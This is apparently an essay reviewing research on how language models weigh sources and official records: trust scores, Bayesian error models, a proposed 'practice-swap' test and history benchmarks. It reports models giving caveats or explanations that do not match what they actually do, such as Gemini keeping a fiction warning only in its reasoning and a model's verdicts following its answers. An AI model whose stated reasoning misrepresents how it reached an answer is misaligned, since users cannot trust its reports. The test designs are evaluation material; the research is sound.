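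A model can also score low for reasons other than poor judgment of sources. In 48% of trials the model did not change its answer at all, often because its first answer was right and it had no need to weigh the source's reputation. A model might also discount a quotation because a respectable newspaper is unlikely to have printed a figure three times too high. The researchers partly checked this by telling GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that a web search had confirmed the quotation, which made little difference. These reasons can explain why the correlations are well below 1, but probably not why they are so close to 0.

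The larger limitation of Learn2Discern is that every source was a news outlet. A newspaper's general reputation is only a weak guide to whether it has the right teacher-to-pupil ratio for Haiti in 1984. The education ministry that collected the figure would be much better placed to know it, but might also have a reason to make it look good. Learn2Discern doesn't test whether models take into account what a source is placed to know or its motive to misreport.

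### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap between judging a source and acting on the judgement. They generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of different websites, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to a fan-fiction archive. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents and to abstain if nothing reliable remained. These are the error rates when the untrustworthy document was a piece of fan fiction:

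| Model | Only the story has the answer | The story contradicts Britannica | Summary written from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The last three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They nearly always chose the encyclopaedia when it was available. When they had only the story, they mostly took an agency's budget figure from it.

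The second situation more closely resembles the usual one with official records, since a prison's account of a death may be the only one. A model that picks the better of two sources well may still accept a lone source without comment. The test is a little harsh because it counts any response except abstention as an error. An answer that gave the budget and said it came from a work of fiction would be acceptable source criticism, though it would break the instructions.

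Ahdritz and Kleiman also describe an error Gemini 2.5 Pro made in one summary. The model wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the document with caution. It then wrote in its draft that the agency might run grants, an idea found only in the story, and included the grant programme's name in the final version. The caveat appeared only in the reasoning, so it was of no use to readers of the summary.

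### Trust that depends on the subject

Language models can trust a source more on one subject than on another. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 7B, on research papers with equivalent content but different journal names. The models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% when it was computer vision. This is a sensible way to use a journal's name, and the models could not have done it with a single trust score for each source.

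The models relied less on the subject when choosing news. Khan and colleagues gave them reports on 3,855 real events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and swapped the outlets' names between the articles. The models' choices shifted noticeably towards the articles that now carried a favoured outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

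These models have strong preferences between outlets, but those in Learn2Discern hardly distinguished between them. The most likely explanation is that Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between sources, while Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to revise an answer of their own. A source's name has the most influence when a model has little else to go on.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) tests whether a source's accuracy on one subject makes language models believe it more on others. Each prompt describes a fictional village where two men forecast the river level every week. A log shows that one was right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. One of them then explains something else, such as a summer fever, which he blames either on the goat pens or on spirits from the burial ground. The table shows how much more the model believed a claim when it came from the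 better forecaster, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Five of the six models gave the better forecaster credit on natural causes but almost none on spirits, partly because they gave claims about spirits almost no credence to begin with. When Guan had the models play villagers in a world where spirits exist, the gap remained in four of the five and disappeared in the fifth, Qwen.

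The column for natural causes is more worrying for anyone who works with records. A source's skill at reading a river is weak evidence that it knows what causes a fever, but GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave that skill slightly more weight on questions like the cause of a fever than on questions about the river itself. Within what these two models treated as ordinary factual matters, a good record on one question worked much like a single trust score for all of them. The same habit could lead a model to conclude that a police force is probably right about who threw the first punch because it always gets the date of an arrest right.

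### State media and rival governments

Researchers have done much less with real public bodies. One exception, *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), tests four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and versions of Grok and Qwen) and varies the authority behind a claim, up to the World Health Organization. As the authority rose, all four models moved towards clearly false claims but away from absolutist ones. A careful reader who sees a plainly false statement under the WHO's name should first doubt that the WHO made it, though some movement towards the claim would be reasonable if it had.

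Most other work concerns state media, which carry governments' versions of events but are not official records. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million state media articles and let four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B) consult them on 251 disputed territories. Russian outlets, for example, write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian ones write that Russia annexed it.

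When the models retrieved one country's state media, their answers shifted towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments aim at foreigners. When the models could read the state media of all the claimants, their answers varied less between languages but agreed least with Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues used as the standard of factual accuracy. Reading both sides, which is normally good advice, seems to have made the answers more uniform but not more accurate, at least by that measure.

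A government can also influence a model through its training text, even when the model retrieves nothing. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. They also found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This second finding is only a correlation, but Li and colleagues note that the same team also trained models further on Chinese state-coordinated media, and that this made the models more favourable to the Chinese government.

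Language models can also be biased against a source. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale found that four models agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to "a person from China". *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) recounts an example in which a model's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% with no author to 0% with a Chinese one, because the model predicted that a Chinese person would share the government's position.

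Historians usually consider a statement more likely to be sincere when it goes against what its author's government wants. In this case, the model used a stereotype about the source to override what the source had said. The statement in this case was an opinion, not a report of fact, so the case does not show how the model would treat a Chinese document.

### How the record was made

Some evaluations include a trust score. *NewsBench* (2026) rates the sources that AI answers cite from 0 to 100, using only the type of source and a mark against state-controlled media. Government websites that publish official records never get the mark. This is reasonable for a land registry, but less reasonable for a prison service that reports on deaths in its own cells.

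A few studies come closer to source criticism by varying how a source knows something. In Guan's village, the better forecaster sometimes said he read a marked post in the water and sometimes said a river spirit told him. His results were the same either way, but all six models gave his record less weight on natural causes when he credited the spirit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, his advantage fell from 22.9 points to 7.9. So models can respond to how a source says it got its information, although crediting a river spirit is a much more obvious clue than anything in a police manual.

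*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that six models gave a claim far more weight when it came with a valid method and statistics, while jargon from the wrong field did not persuade them. But impossible statistics still had about 74% of the effect of valid ones. The models responded to the presence of a method but did not check the numbers against it. In an invented example, a police force says it audited 40 reports and found 12.3% of them misclassified, which is impossible because four reports would be 10% and five would be 12.5%.

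Newer models may be better at recognizing when a record depends on its recorder's decisions. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) includes a task about child-welfare agencies, which investigate some reports of harm and screen out others. A model has to write a program that predicts what would happen to a child if the agency did *not* step in. The records mostly cannot show this directly, because the agency did step in for many children. Across the whole study, when prompts explained the context, 8.1% of responses from an initial set of models misleadingly claimed to estimate the requested outcome, compared with 0.15% from a later set of frontier models. A program that used the wrong outcome but was honest about it did not count as misleading.

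Better information about a record may also make models rely less on its label. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studied 12 models as they chose products, hotels and research papers. When one item came from a favoured site and its rival from a disfavoured one, the models chose the favoured site's item about two-thirds of the time, even though it met one requirement fewer. The preference shrank when the researchers filled in missing details about the items, so the models seem to have been using the site's name partly to guess those details.

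None of these experiments changes only the recording practice while keeping the public body and its statement the same. An experiment could do this with two entries for a death in custody that name the same prison and give heart failure as the cause. A guard would have written one, and an outside pathologist would have written the other after an examination. A model would believe both entries equally if it had a single trust score for the prison, but not if it reasoned about how each recorder is likely to err.

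## Knowing how a source errs, and acting on it

To use a recorder's error model, a reader combines it with what they already know. Bayes' rule, written for any number of possible truths, is:

P(truth | entry) is proportional to P(truth) × P(entry | truth)

P(truth) is how likely each possibility was before anyone read the entry. P(entry | truth) is the chance of the entry if that possibility is true, and it comes from the error model. The reader multiplies the two for each possibility, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

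Suppose 40% of a city's assaults are aggravated, meaning that the attacker used a weapon or caused serious injury. Officers record 30% of these as simple assaults, and they record 2% of simple assaults as aggravated. With these invented rates, 1,000 assaults would look like this:

| | Recorded as aggravated | Recorded as simple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Simple | 12 | 588 | 600 |
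| Total | 292 | 708 | 1,000 |

An assault recorded as "simple" has a 16.9% chance of having been aggravated (120 out of 708), compared with 95.9% for one recorded as "aggravated" (280 out of 292).

Suppose a reader knows only that 86.8% of the entries are right and applies that score to both labels. Bayes' rule then gives a 9.2% probability that a case entered as "simple" was actually aggravated, and an 81.4% probability for a case entered as "aggravated". The reader therefore trusts "simple" too much and "aggravated" too little. No single score corrects both errors, because raising it worsens the first and lowering it worsens the second. A detective using this score to look for misfiled aggravated cases would expect about 65 among the 708 "simple" entries, but there are 120.

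Anyone who knows roughly how common aggravated assault is, perhaps from a victim survey, can tell without an audit that the errors mostly go one way. If officers were right 86.8% of the time about both kinds of assault, they would have recorded about 426 as aggravated, not 292.

How far to trust an entry also depends on both the error model and how common aggravated assaults are in the district. If only 10% of assaults there were aggravated, an assault that the same officers recorded as "simple" would have a 3.3% chance of being aggravated.

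### Which mistakes a source makes

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out how far a perfectly rational reader should move when a source proposes an answer. The odds of that answer against any particular alternative should change by this factor:

r / (1 − r) × 1 / ν

Here r is how often the source is right, and ν is the share of its mistakes that produce this particular wrong answer when the alternative is true.

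For example, suppose officers choose the right category 80% of the time. When they get a burglary wrong, they always write "theft". When they get a robbery wrong, they write "theft" only one time in 20. An entry of "theft" multiplies the odds of theft against burglary by 4, and against robbery by 80. The entry is therefore good evidence against a robbery but fairly weak evidence against a burglary, even though the officers are equally accurate about both offences.

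A single trust score is enough only if the source is right equally often whatever the truth is and spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. The officers in the assault example correctly record 70% of aggravated assaults and 98% of simple ones. A single score would therefore fail there, even though each entry has only one possible wrong answer.

### Following a stated error rate

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use a description of how a source errs when they are given one. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and each question came with a hint from a predictor and a statement of how often that predictor was right. This was an easy case because the predictor's mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, so its accuracy was enough to describe its errors. A predictor that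 is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect. If it is right less often than that, its hint should make a model less likely to choose the suggested answer.

Two very small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the suggested answer even when the predictor's stated accuracy was 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by about 360, but it multiplied them by only 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models did move away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative evidence if someone else had already drawn the conclusion.

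Guo and colleagues also placed hints inside a mock retrieved document with an explicit warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the hints' influence on the models but did not eliminate it. Models this small are far less capable than those in popular chatbots, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models. The test is still worth repeating on large models, because people often give a chatbot an official figure with a warning about it.

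Kawada and Kellis found a different departure from Bayes' rule in larger open-weight models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They measured how strongly a model favoured each answer to an arithmetic problem, showed it someone else's answer, and measured again. They describe the result with a prior weight, w:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the new evidence

Under Bayes' rule, w is 1, because new evidence adds to what the reader already knew without erasing any of it. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model had favoured one answer over another by 9 to 1, that preference would count as only 1.6 to 1 at the lowest weight and 4.2 to 1 at the highest.

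The weight that models gave their own view also depended on where the suggested answer came from. It was 0.30 to 0.85 when a user offered the answer and 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did, and it was lower against the tool for all nine models. Many official records reach a model through a search tool, but the tools in this experiment were calculators and similar programs. Those deserve more deference on arithmetic than a police database does on what happened in a street, and nobody knows whether models would make that distinction.

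A model could be right to discount its prior views somewhat when it evaluates official figures. Its prior for a death toll may already come from the official announcement, repeated in a hundred news articles in its training data. If it then retrieves the announcement itself, it should not count the same source twice, a complication that arithmetic problems don't have.

In the same study, Gemma-4-31B accepted a wrong answer 65% of the time when it matched the model's own most common mistake, compared with 6% for other similar wrong answers. If the press repeats an official error often enough, a model could start making the same mistake on its own, and the record would then seem to confirm it.

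### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis also compared models' statements about an answer with what the models do with it. Their clearest case is a type of logic puzzle that lists conditions and asks for true-or-false values that meet them all. Finding such values can be hard, but checking them only requires going through the conditions one by one.

Twelve models received sets of values that each broke at least one condition of a puzzle. When asked to check the sets and allowed to show their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90%. When asked to solve the same puzzles with the same sets offered as suggestions, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the sets they had rejected when checking. Qwen3-32B rejected every faulty set when checking but adopted all of them when solving. In physics and biology tasks, adoption after rejection varied more, from 42% to 99% where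 the researchers could measure it well.

The rejection rates could be misleading, because a model that rejected every set would have scored 100% on a batch of faulty ones. But eleven models also judged individual conditions better than chance, so most of them had at least some ability to check.

The models were less inconsistent than they appear from these numbers. They checked and solved in separate conversations, so no model could see that it had already rejected the answer it was adopting. Most also barely tried to check while solving. In the science tasks, ten of the twelve typically wrote no more than 33 tokens (roughly, word fragments) of working, out of the 4,096 allowed. Gemma-4-31B, which did use the space, adopted 45% of wrong answers when its working was short and 21% when it was long. Much of the problem may be that models don't check unless asked.

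That would matter for official records, because people rarely ask a model to check them. A model might give good reasons to doubt a prison's account of a death when a user asks whether the account is reliable, but copy the prison's entry without comment when asked for a table of deaths in custody by cause.

### Recognising the better source

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran the most direct test of whether recognising a better source changes a model's judgement. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios and tested 13 models. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about something like which cabinet a binder is in. One observer's earlier reports were right in 7 of 8 cases and the other's in 4 of 8.

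In one conversation, the model has to name the observer with the better record. In a separate conversation, it has to choose the better-supported answer. The researchers then swap the two observers' records, change nothing else, and check whether the model's choice changes.

With two possible answers, someone who is right half the time does no better than guessing. Unless something else in the scenario strongly favours one answer, a sensible reader should side with the better observer and change sides after the swap. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns show how many percentage points each change moved the model's choices.

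| Model | Named the better observer | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of reports having separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All seven models could nearly always tell which observer had the better record. GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time because of this knowledge, but Qwen3.8-27B never did. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a milder gap between knowing and acting, in which models' answers only partly followed their own ratings of news outlets.

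The 99.5% figure may overstate how well Qwen3.8-27B understood the records. When both observers had equally good records, it almost never recognised that they were equal, while GPT-6 Sol did so 99% of the time. But poor reading of the records cannot be the whole explanation, because swapping the records still had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices when Zhang and colleagues added the exact counts to the prompt.

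The last column concerns whether two reports trace back to separate observations or to the same one. This strongly affected GPT-5.4's choices but hardly affected those of its successor, GPT-6 Sol. The observers' records also varied in that test, and GPT-6 Sol followed them almost completely, so little else could change its choices. GPT-6 Sol did respond to independence in a simpler test, where two messengers passed on either one observation or two separate ones. There, the difference moved its choices by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. A model's sensitivity to independence depends on what other evidence is available, so a single test can give a badly wrong estimate of it.

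These percentages record only which answer a model chose. A model whose confidence in an answer falls from 51% to 49% switches to another answer, while a drop from 95% to 60% leaves its choice unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B's confidence may therefore have fallen without the test detecting it.

A record of 7 right out of 8 is also a single trust score. GPT-6 Sol's perfect result shows that it can act on such a score, which is useful. But the scenarios do not test whether it can act on a pattern of errors, such as the officers' habit of downgrading assaults.

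### Getting models to use what they notice

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models pay more attention to the observers' records by adding text just before the final question. They used all 500 scenarios. The table shows how many points the models' choices moved when the records were swapped.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
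| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts plus a general rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule was to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events took place. It favoured neither answer. In the two 27B models, restating the facts helped, organising them added little, and the rule made the largest difference. The 9B model still ignored the records, though the rule made it respond more to whether reports had separate origins.

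The irrelevant text served as a control. Paragraph order strongly influenced both 27B models' choices, and the irrelevant text alone cut this influence by more than half. Without the control, the researchers might have credited the restated facts with all the improvement.

Such a large effect from a short instruction is encouraging. But the instruction names what the test measures, so some of the gain is just the models following it. The results also show only that the models gave the records more weight, not whether they gave them the right weight. And most people who ask a chatbot about a crime figure won't know to supply an audit of the police and a rule for using it. Training could perhaps make the habit permanent.

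### Caveats that leave the estimate unchanged

Imagine telling a model that a police force recorded 292 of 1,000 assaults as aggravated, and giving it the error rates from the first example. Asked what share of assaults were really aggravated, it replies, "About 29%, though police may under-record serious assaults." The caveat is true and shows that the model noticed the flaw. The estimate, however, is just the recorded share. If s is the true share, the error rates imply

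0.292 = 0.70 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s)

so s is 0.40. A reader will probably remember 29%, and may trust it more because the answer sounded careful.

No one could calculate 40% without the error rates. But a model that can identify officers' tendency to downgrade assaults should at least give a range mostly above 29%. If its range is 27% to 31%, the caveat has not affected its estimate.

There is also some evidence that a model's comments on a source can follow from its answer instead of guiding it. Kawada and Kellis altered the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B so that it stopped adopting suggested answers to 60 arithmetic problems. Asked for its verdict before answering, the model still called 58 of the 60 suggestions correct, as it had without the alteration. Asked afterwards, it called all 60 incorrect, in line with the answers it had just given. The study tested one small model from 2024, and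 newer models that reason at length may behave differently, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as proof of how it reached its estimate.

A good answer changes the estimate and explains why. A model might instead raise its estimate to 40% without explaining the change. That answer would be more accurate than the one with the caveat, but the user couldn't check it and might think the model had misread the police figure.

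### The practice-swap test

The kind of swap that Zhang and colleagues used also suits official records. A tester alters the recording practice, keeps the figure and everything else the same, and checks whether the estimate changes.

The following design uses invented audits. In every version, the police recorded 292 of 1,000 assaults as aggravated, and the model has to estimate how many really were.

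| What an audit found | Aggravated recorded as simple | Simple recorded as aggravated | True share implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers downgrade | 30% | 2% | 40.0% |
| Officers upgrade | 5% | 10% | 22.6% |
| Officers are accurate | 2% | 1% | 29.1% |
| Officers downgrade, and the force has moved offices | 30% | 2% | 40.0% |

The main result is how far the estimate moves between the first two versions, compared with how far it should:

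response = (estimate if officers downgrade − estimate if they upgrade) / (40.0 − 22.6)

A model scores 0 if it answers 29.2% both times, however good its caveats are, and 1 if it changes its estimate by the right amount. A score well above 1 means the model overreacts to flaws, and a test should also catch this unsupported suspicion of official records. The tester should also check the estimates themselves, since a model could change its estimate by the right amount from the wrong starting point.

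The other two versions are controls. In one, the audit finds that officers are accurate, so a model that changes its estimate is reacting to the mention of an audit rather than to its findings. In the other, the officers move offices, which should not affect the estimate.

In separate conversations, the tester asks which way the source's errors go. This distinguishes a model that cannot identify the flaw from one that identifies it but does not act on it. The two need different remedies, because explaining police recording to a model will not help if the model already understands it.

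Questions about single entries can show whether a model uses an error model or just a trust score. Suppose that 40% of assaults are aggravated, as before, and that the share officers downgrade doubles from 30% to 60%:

| Chance that the assault was aggravated | 30% downgraded | 60% downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of "simple", using the error model | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Entry of "aggravated", using the error model | 95.9% | 93.0% |
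| Entry of "simple", using a single score | 9.2% | 18.3% |
| Entry of "aggravated", using a single score | 81.4% | 66.4% |

If the police downgrade offences more often, that is a strong reason to doubt entries of "simple" but almost no reason to doubt entries of "aggravated". A model that becomes much more suspicious of both is treating the police as generally less reliable.

The best models of late 2026 will probably find this version easy, because the error rates are in the prompt and the problem looks like a textbook exercise. A harder version would leave out the rates and describe the practice in ordinary language. One text could say that commanders have to explain every aggravated assault at a morning meeting, and the other that the force receives extra money for each one. The estimate should be higher for the first text, though there is no exact answer. The tester could also put the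 description in the middle of a long inspection report, where it would probably appear in a real user's documents.

A correct estimate does not show how much new evidence would change it. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the counts, and then added more tosses. The new tosses moved the models' estimates as if the original 64 had been 20 to 53 tosses when listed and 9 to 151 when summarised. When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, the range was 58 to 67 in either form.

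Official figures usually arrive as summaries, so a model may trust them much more or much less than the evidence justifies. After each version of the practice-swap test, the tester can add the same new evidence, such as a local hospital's count of assault injuries. The model's estimate should move further when the recording practice described gives less reason to rely on the police figure.

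## How well models handle historical documents

The practice-swap test needs only a few lines of invented text. Real records can run to thousands of pages of old handwriting, and their terms may have changed meaning since they were written. Researchers have tested models on a lot of historical material but have seldom tested whether they can judge a source.

Models are best at reading the text of historical documents. RISE, a research-support service at the University of Basel, runs a continuing set of tests on digitised documents. The top scores are about 99 out of 100 for printed German Gothic type, 88 for fifteenth-century manuscripts and 61 for printed lists of companies. Models differ a lot on some tasks. On twentieth-century business letters, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 89 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56. The best score is 97 on index cards from a 1940s British blacklist of companies, but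 copying the names on a card correctly doesn't require any information about who put the company on the list or why.

### The imperial examination benchmark

For about 1,300 years, China selected officials by written examination. In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on the history of that system. Six historians wrote 400 questions based on 125 works, including official documents of the Qing dynasty, and 10,891 criteria for scoring the answers. Some questions require the model to explain a term, some to give facts and some to make an argument. In the remaining 40, the model writes an essay as a candidate of the time. An essay that uses an emperor's name loses 60 points, because this could have disqualified a real candidate.

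Another model, DeepSeek-R1, decided which criteria each answer met. The table shows the highest share that any model met for five kinds of criterion.

| Criterion | What the answer must do | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Classical writing | Follow the fixed parts of an examination essay | 100% |
| Comprehensive evaluation | Assess the significance of an event or institution | 49% |
| Evidentiary reasoning | Support a conclusion with specific evidence | 38% |
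| Fact organisation | Describe how an institution arose, changed and ended | 26% |
| Viewpoint integration | Present scholars' views and connect them | 23% |

Most models met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for viewpoint integration, which require an answer to bring in recent scholarship, state the mainstream view and relate different scholars' positions to one another. Gao and colleagues conclude that models are poor at resolving conflicting historical records, but a model that has not learned the Chinese academic literature will fail these criteria even if it would handle two conflicting records well. The sample is also small, with only 97 of these criteria, of which the best model met about 22. The historians discarded questions that were too contested for stable criteria, which probably removed some of the disputes that would have tested reconciliation best.

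The models answered from memory, and some may not have known what the examiners wanted. Gao and colleagues tried a prompt that listed points to cover and told models to set out rival views where historians disagree. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the first three kinds of question rose from 13 to 26 out of 100, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed at about 27.

About 20 history professors and doctoral students averaged 29 from memory and 61 when they could consult references. The best models reached about 34 without references. Passages from Chinese Wikipedia helped the models less, on average, than the better prompt did. Giving the models the 125 works would allow a fairer comparison with historians who could consult references.

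The grading is imperfect too. DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, including those from a version of the same model, and its scores correlated with historians' at 0.77 on a sample of 50. The published example of an essay question dates the 46th year of the Qianlong reign to 1749 instead of 1781, an error that would lose a model three points.

Gao and colleagues describe an error that matters more for official records than the headline scores do. Some models equated the "metropolitan examination", a term that became standard under the Ming and Qing dynasties, with the "provincial examination" of the earlier Tang and Song. Someone who made this mistake with lists of graduates would be comparing different things under one name, as happens with crime counts when the counting rules change.

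### Is historical reasoning beyond current models?

In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five history benchmarks. Scores fell sharply when questions were not in the models' training data, covered global rather than Western history, or required a written answer instead of multiple choice. Hutchinson concludes that frontier models recognise patterns well but cannot reason historically.

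Guessing explains a small part of the drop in scores from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 will score about 70 when there are four options, because it will guess about ten of the other 40 correctly. The rest of the drop is harder to explain because benchmarks also differ in difficulty and scoring. Even multiple-choice questions can be hard. In *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, models from 2024 and earlier scored between 33.6% and 46% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. Their knowledge was fairly even across world regions, which is some evidence against a sharp divide between Western and global history.

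How well models handle a historical subject may depend more on how much text exists about it than on whether it is Western. In Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues' *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), models scored near the maximum on Polish school-leaving history exams, but consistently lower on Polish history than on global history. In Gao and colleagues' study, models did worst on dynasties with few written records, such as the Liao and Jin.

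Newer results only partly support the conclusion of Hutchinson's paper, submitted in November 2025. Near-maximum scores on the Polish examination are evidence against it, but Trzoss and colleagues found that models repeatedly made the error of reasoning from a source's content instead of analysing the source. For example, if asked the purpose of a Communist Party newspaper's report of a record harvest in 1951, a model making this error would answer that farming had improved. Such answers must have been fairly rare for the scores to be so high, although a school examination requires much less source criticism than archival work.

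*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. No model was fully persuasive, but progress was clear. Models were worse at writing a suitable answer than at picking one out, and reasoning models could usually identify their own written answers as weak. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking solutions to logic puzzles and solving them.

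"Historical reasoning" also covers several abilities, and models may have some and lack others. Following the more reliable observer is one part of source criticism, and GPT-6 Sol did this every time in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. Extra reasoning did little for some models in the imperial examination test (DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 18.8 without it and 18.7 with it), probably because reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. It may help more when the model has the documents. Willison (2025) describes a case in which o1, an early reasoning model, suggested useful interpretations of quotations it was given from the philosopher William James.

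In June 2026, the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* still described reasoning models as largely untested in history, so Hutchinson's conclusion is too general for the evidence. A more informative test would give models the documents and vary them. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a study of matching people's names across Mongol-era sources, recommends this approach because it separates a model's inference from its recall.

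### How labelling errors distort results

Economic historians use models to label thousands of documents, then look for patterns in the labels. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel, 2026) checked GPT-5.5 on 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. The model and the researchers separately marked each paragraph for six emotions and irony.

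The model's emotion labels matched the researchers' 94% of the time, but this figure overstates its skill because any given emotion is absent from most paragraphs. If 10 of 200 paragraphs were ironic, a model that never detected irony would still be 95% accurate. The F1 score, which would be low for such a model, was 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony.

Johansen and colleagues acknowledge they had no prior proof that their own labels were better. They examined two paragraphs closely and argue that the model missed the historical context and misread the writers' positions. These examples are good evidence that the model makes such mistakes, but they don't show how often, since careful readers also disagree about irony.

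Even a few mistakes can matter if they are more common in one period than another. For example, a researcher might want to know whether angry writing became more common between the 1640s and the 1680s. The model might miss more anger in the earlier decade because writers then expressed it in less familiar ways.

| | 1640s | 1680s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Angry paragraphs | 100 | 80 | −20 |
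| Angry paragraphs the model misses | 40 | 5 | |
| Other paragraphs the model labels angry | 0 | 5 | |
| Paragraphs labelled angry | 60 | 80 | +20 |

The model is right about 97.5% of the paragraphs, yet anger appears to rise by two percentage points when it actually fell by two. The model is in effect another recorder, and the rate at which it records anger changed between the decades. A regression of the labels on the decade would also have the wrong sign, because with two groups its slope is the difference between their shares of paragraphs labeled angry. If the model had missed 40% of the angry paragraphs in both decades and made no other mistakes, it would have counted 60 and 48 angry paragraphs, and the direction would have been right.

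Johansen and colleagues did not find such a reversal in the seventeenth-century texts, but they cite a 2024 study by Egami and colleagues showing that one can occur even when precision exceeds 90% or 95%. There is also reason to expect errors to vary by period. Levchenko (2025), in *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, tested 11 models on 1,030 pages of eighteenth-century Russian and found that they tended to modernise the text.

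Johansen and colleagues illustrate distortion with the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. A simple program guessed each person's sex from their name and misclassified about a third of the women as men. This lowered the average income of the supposed men, so the pay gap looked smaller. Women earned about 49% as much as men according to the program's labels, compared with 44% according to the original labels (gaps of 0.713 and 0.822 on the study's logarithmic scale).

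The remedy is to check a random sample by hand and subtract the average error:

corrected share = share the model labels − average of (model's label − correct label) in the checked sample

Waldetoft and colleagues used a related method to estimate Swedish hate crimes. For Stockholm, Johansen and colleagues used the original labels for 326 people and got a corrected gap of 0.814, close to the 0.822 from the full data. In the invented example, the model's share for the 1640s is 6%, and a checked sample would show that this is about four points too low. But with 200 checked paragraphs from each decade, the margin of error on the change would be about three points, which is small enough to reject the apparent rise but too large to establish the fall.

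The correction brings the labels closer to a careful reading of the source, but the source itself may be wrong. If an officer recorded a serious assault as a minor one, the corrected figure will still contain that error even when the model and the historian both read the file correctly. Johansen and colleagues therefore want source criticism to come before any labelling.

### Two designs for archive research

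Some archives now offer assistants that answer questions directly. The European Parliament's Archibot, which uses Anthropic's Claude, searches digitised files and writes a short answer with references. The Parliament has suggested asking it, for example, what the Maastricht Treaty was. The National Library of Luxembourg has a similar tool.

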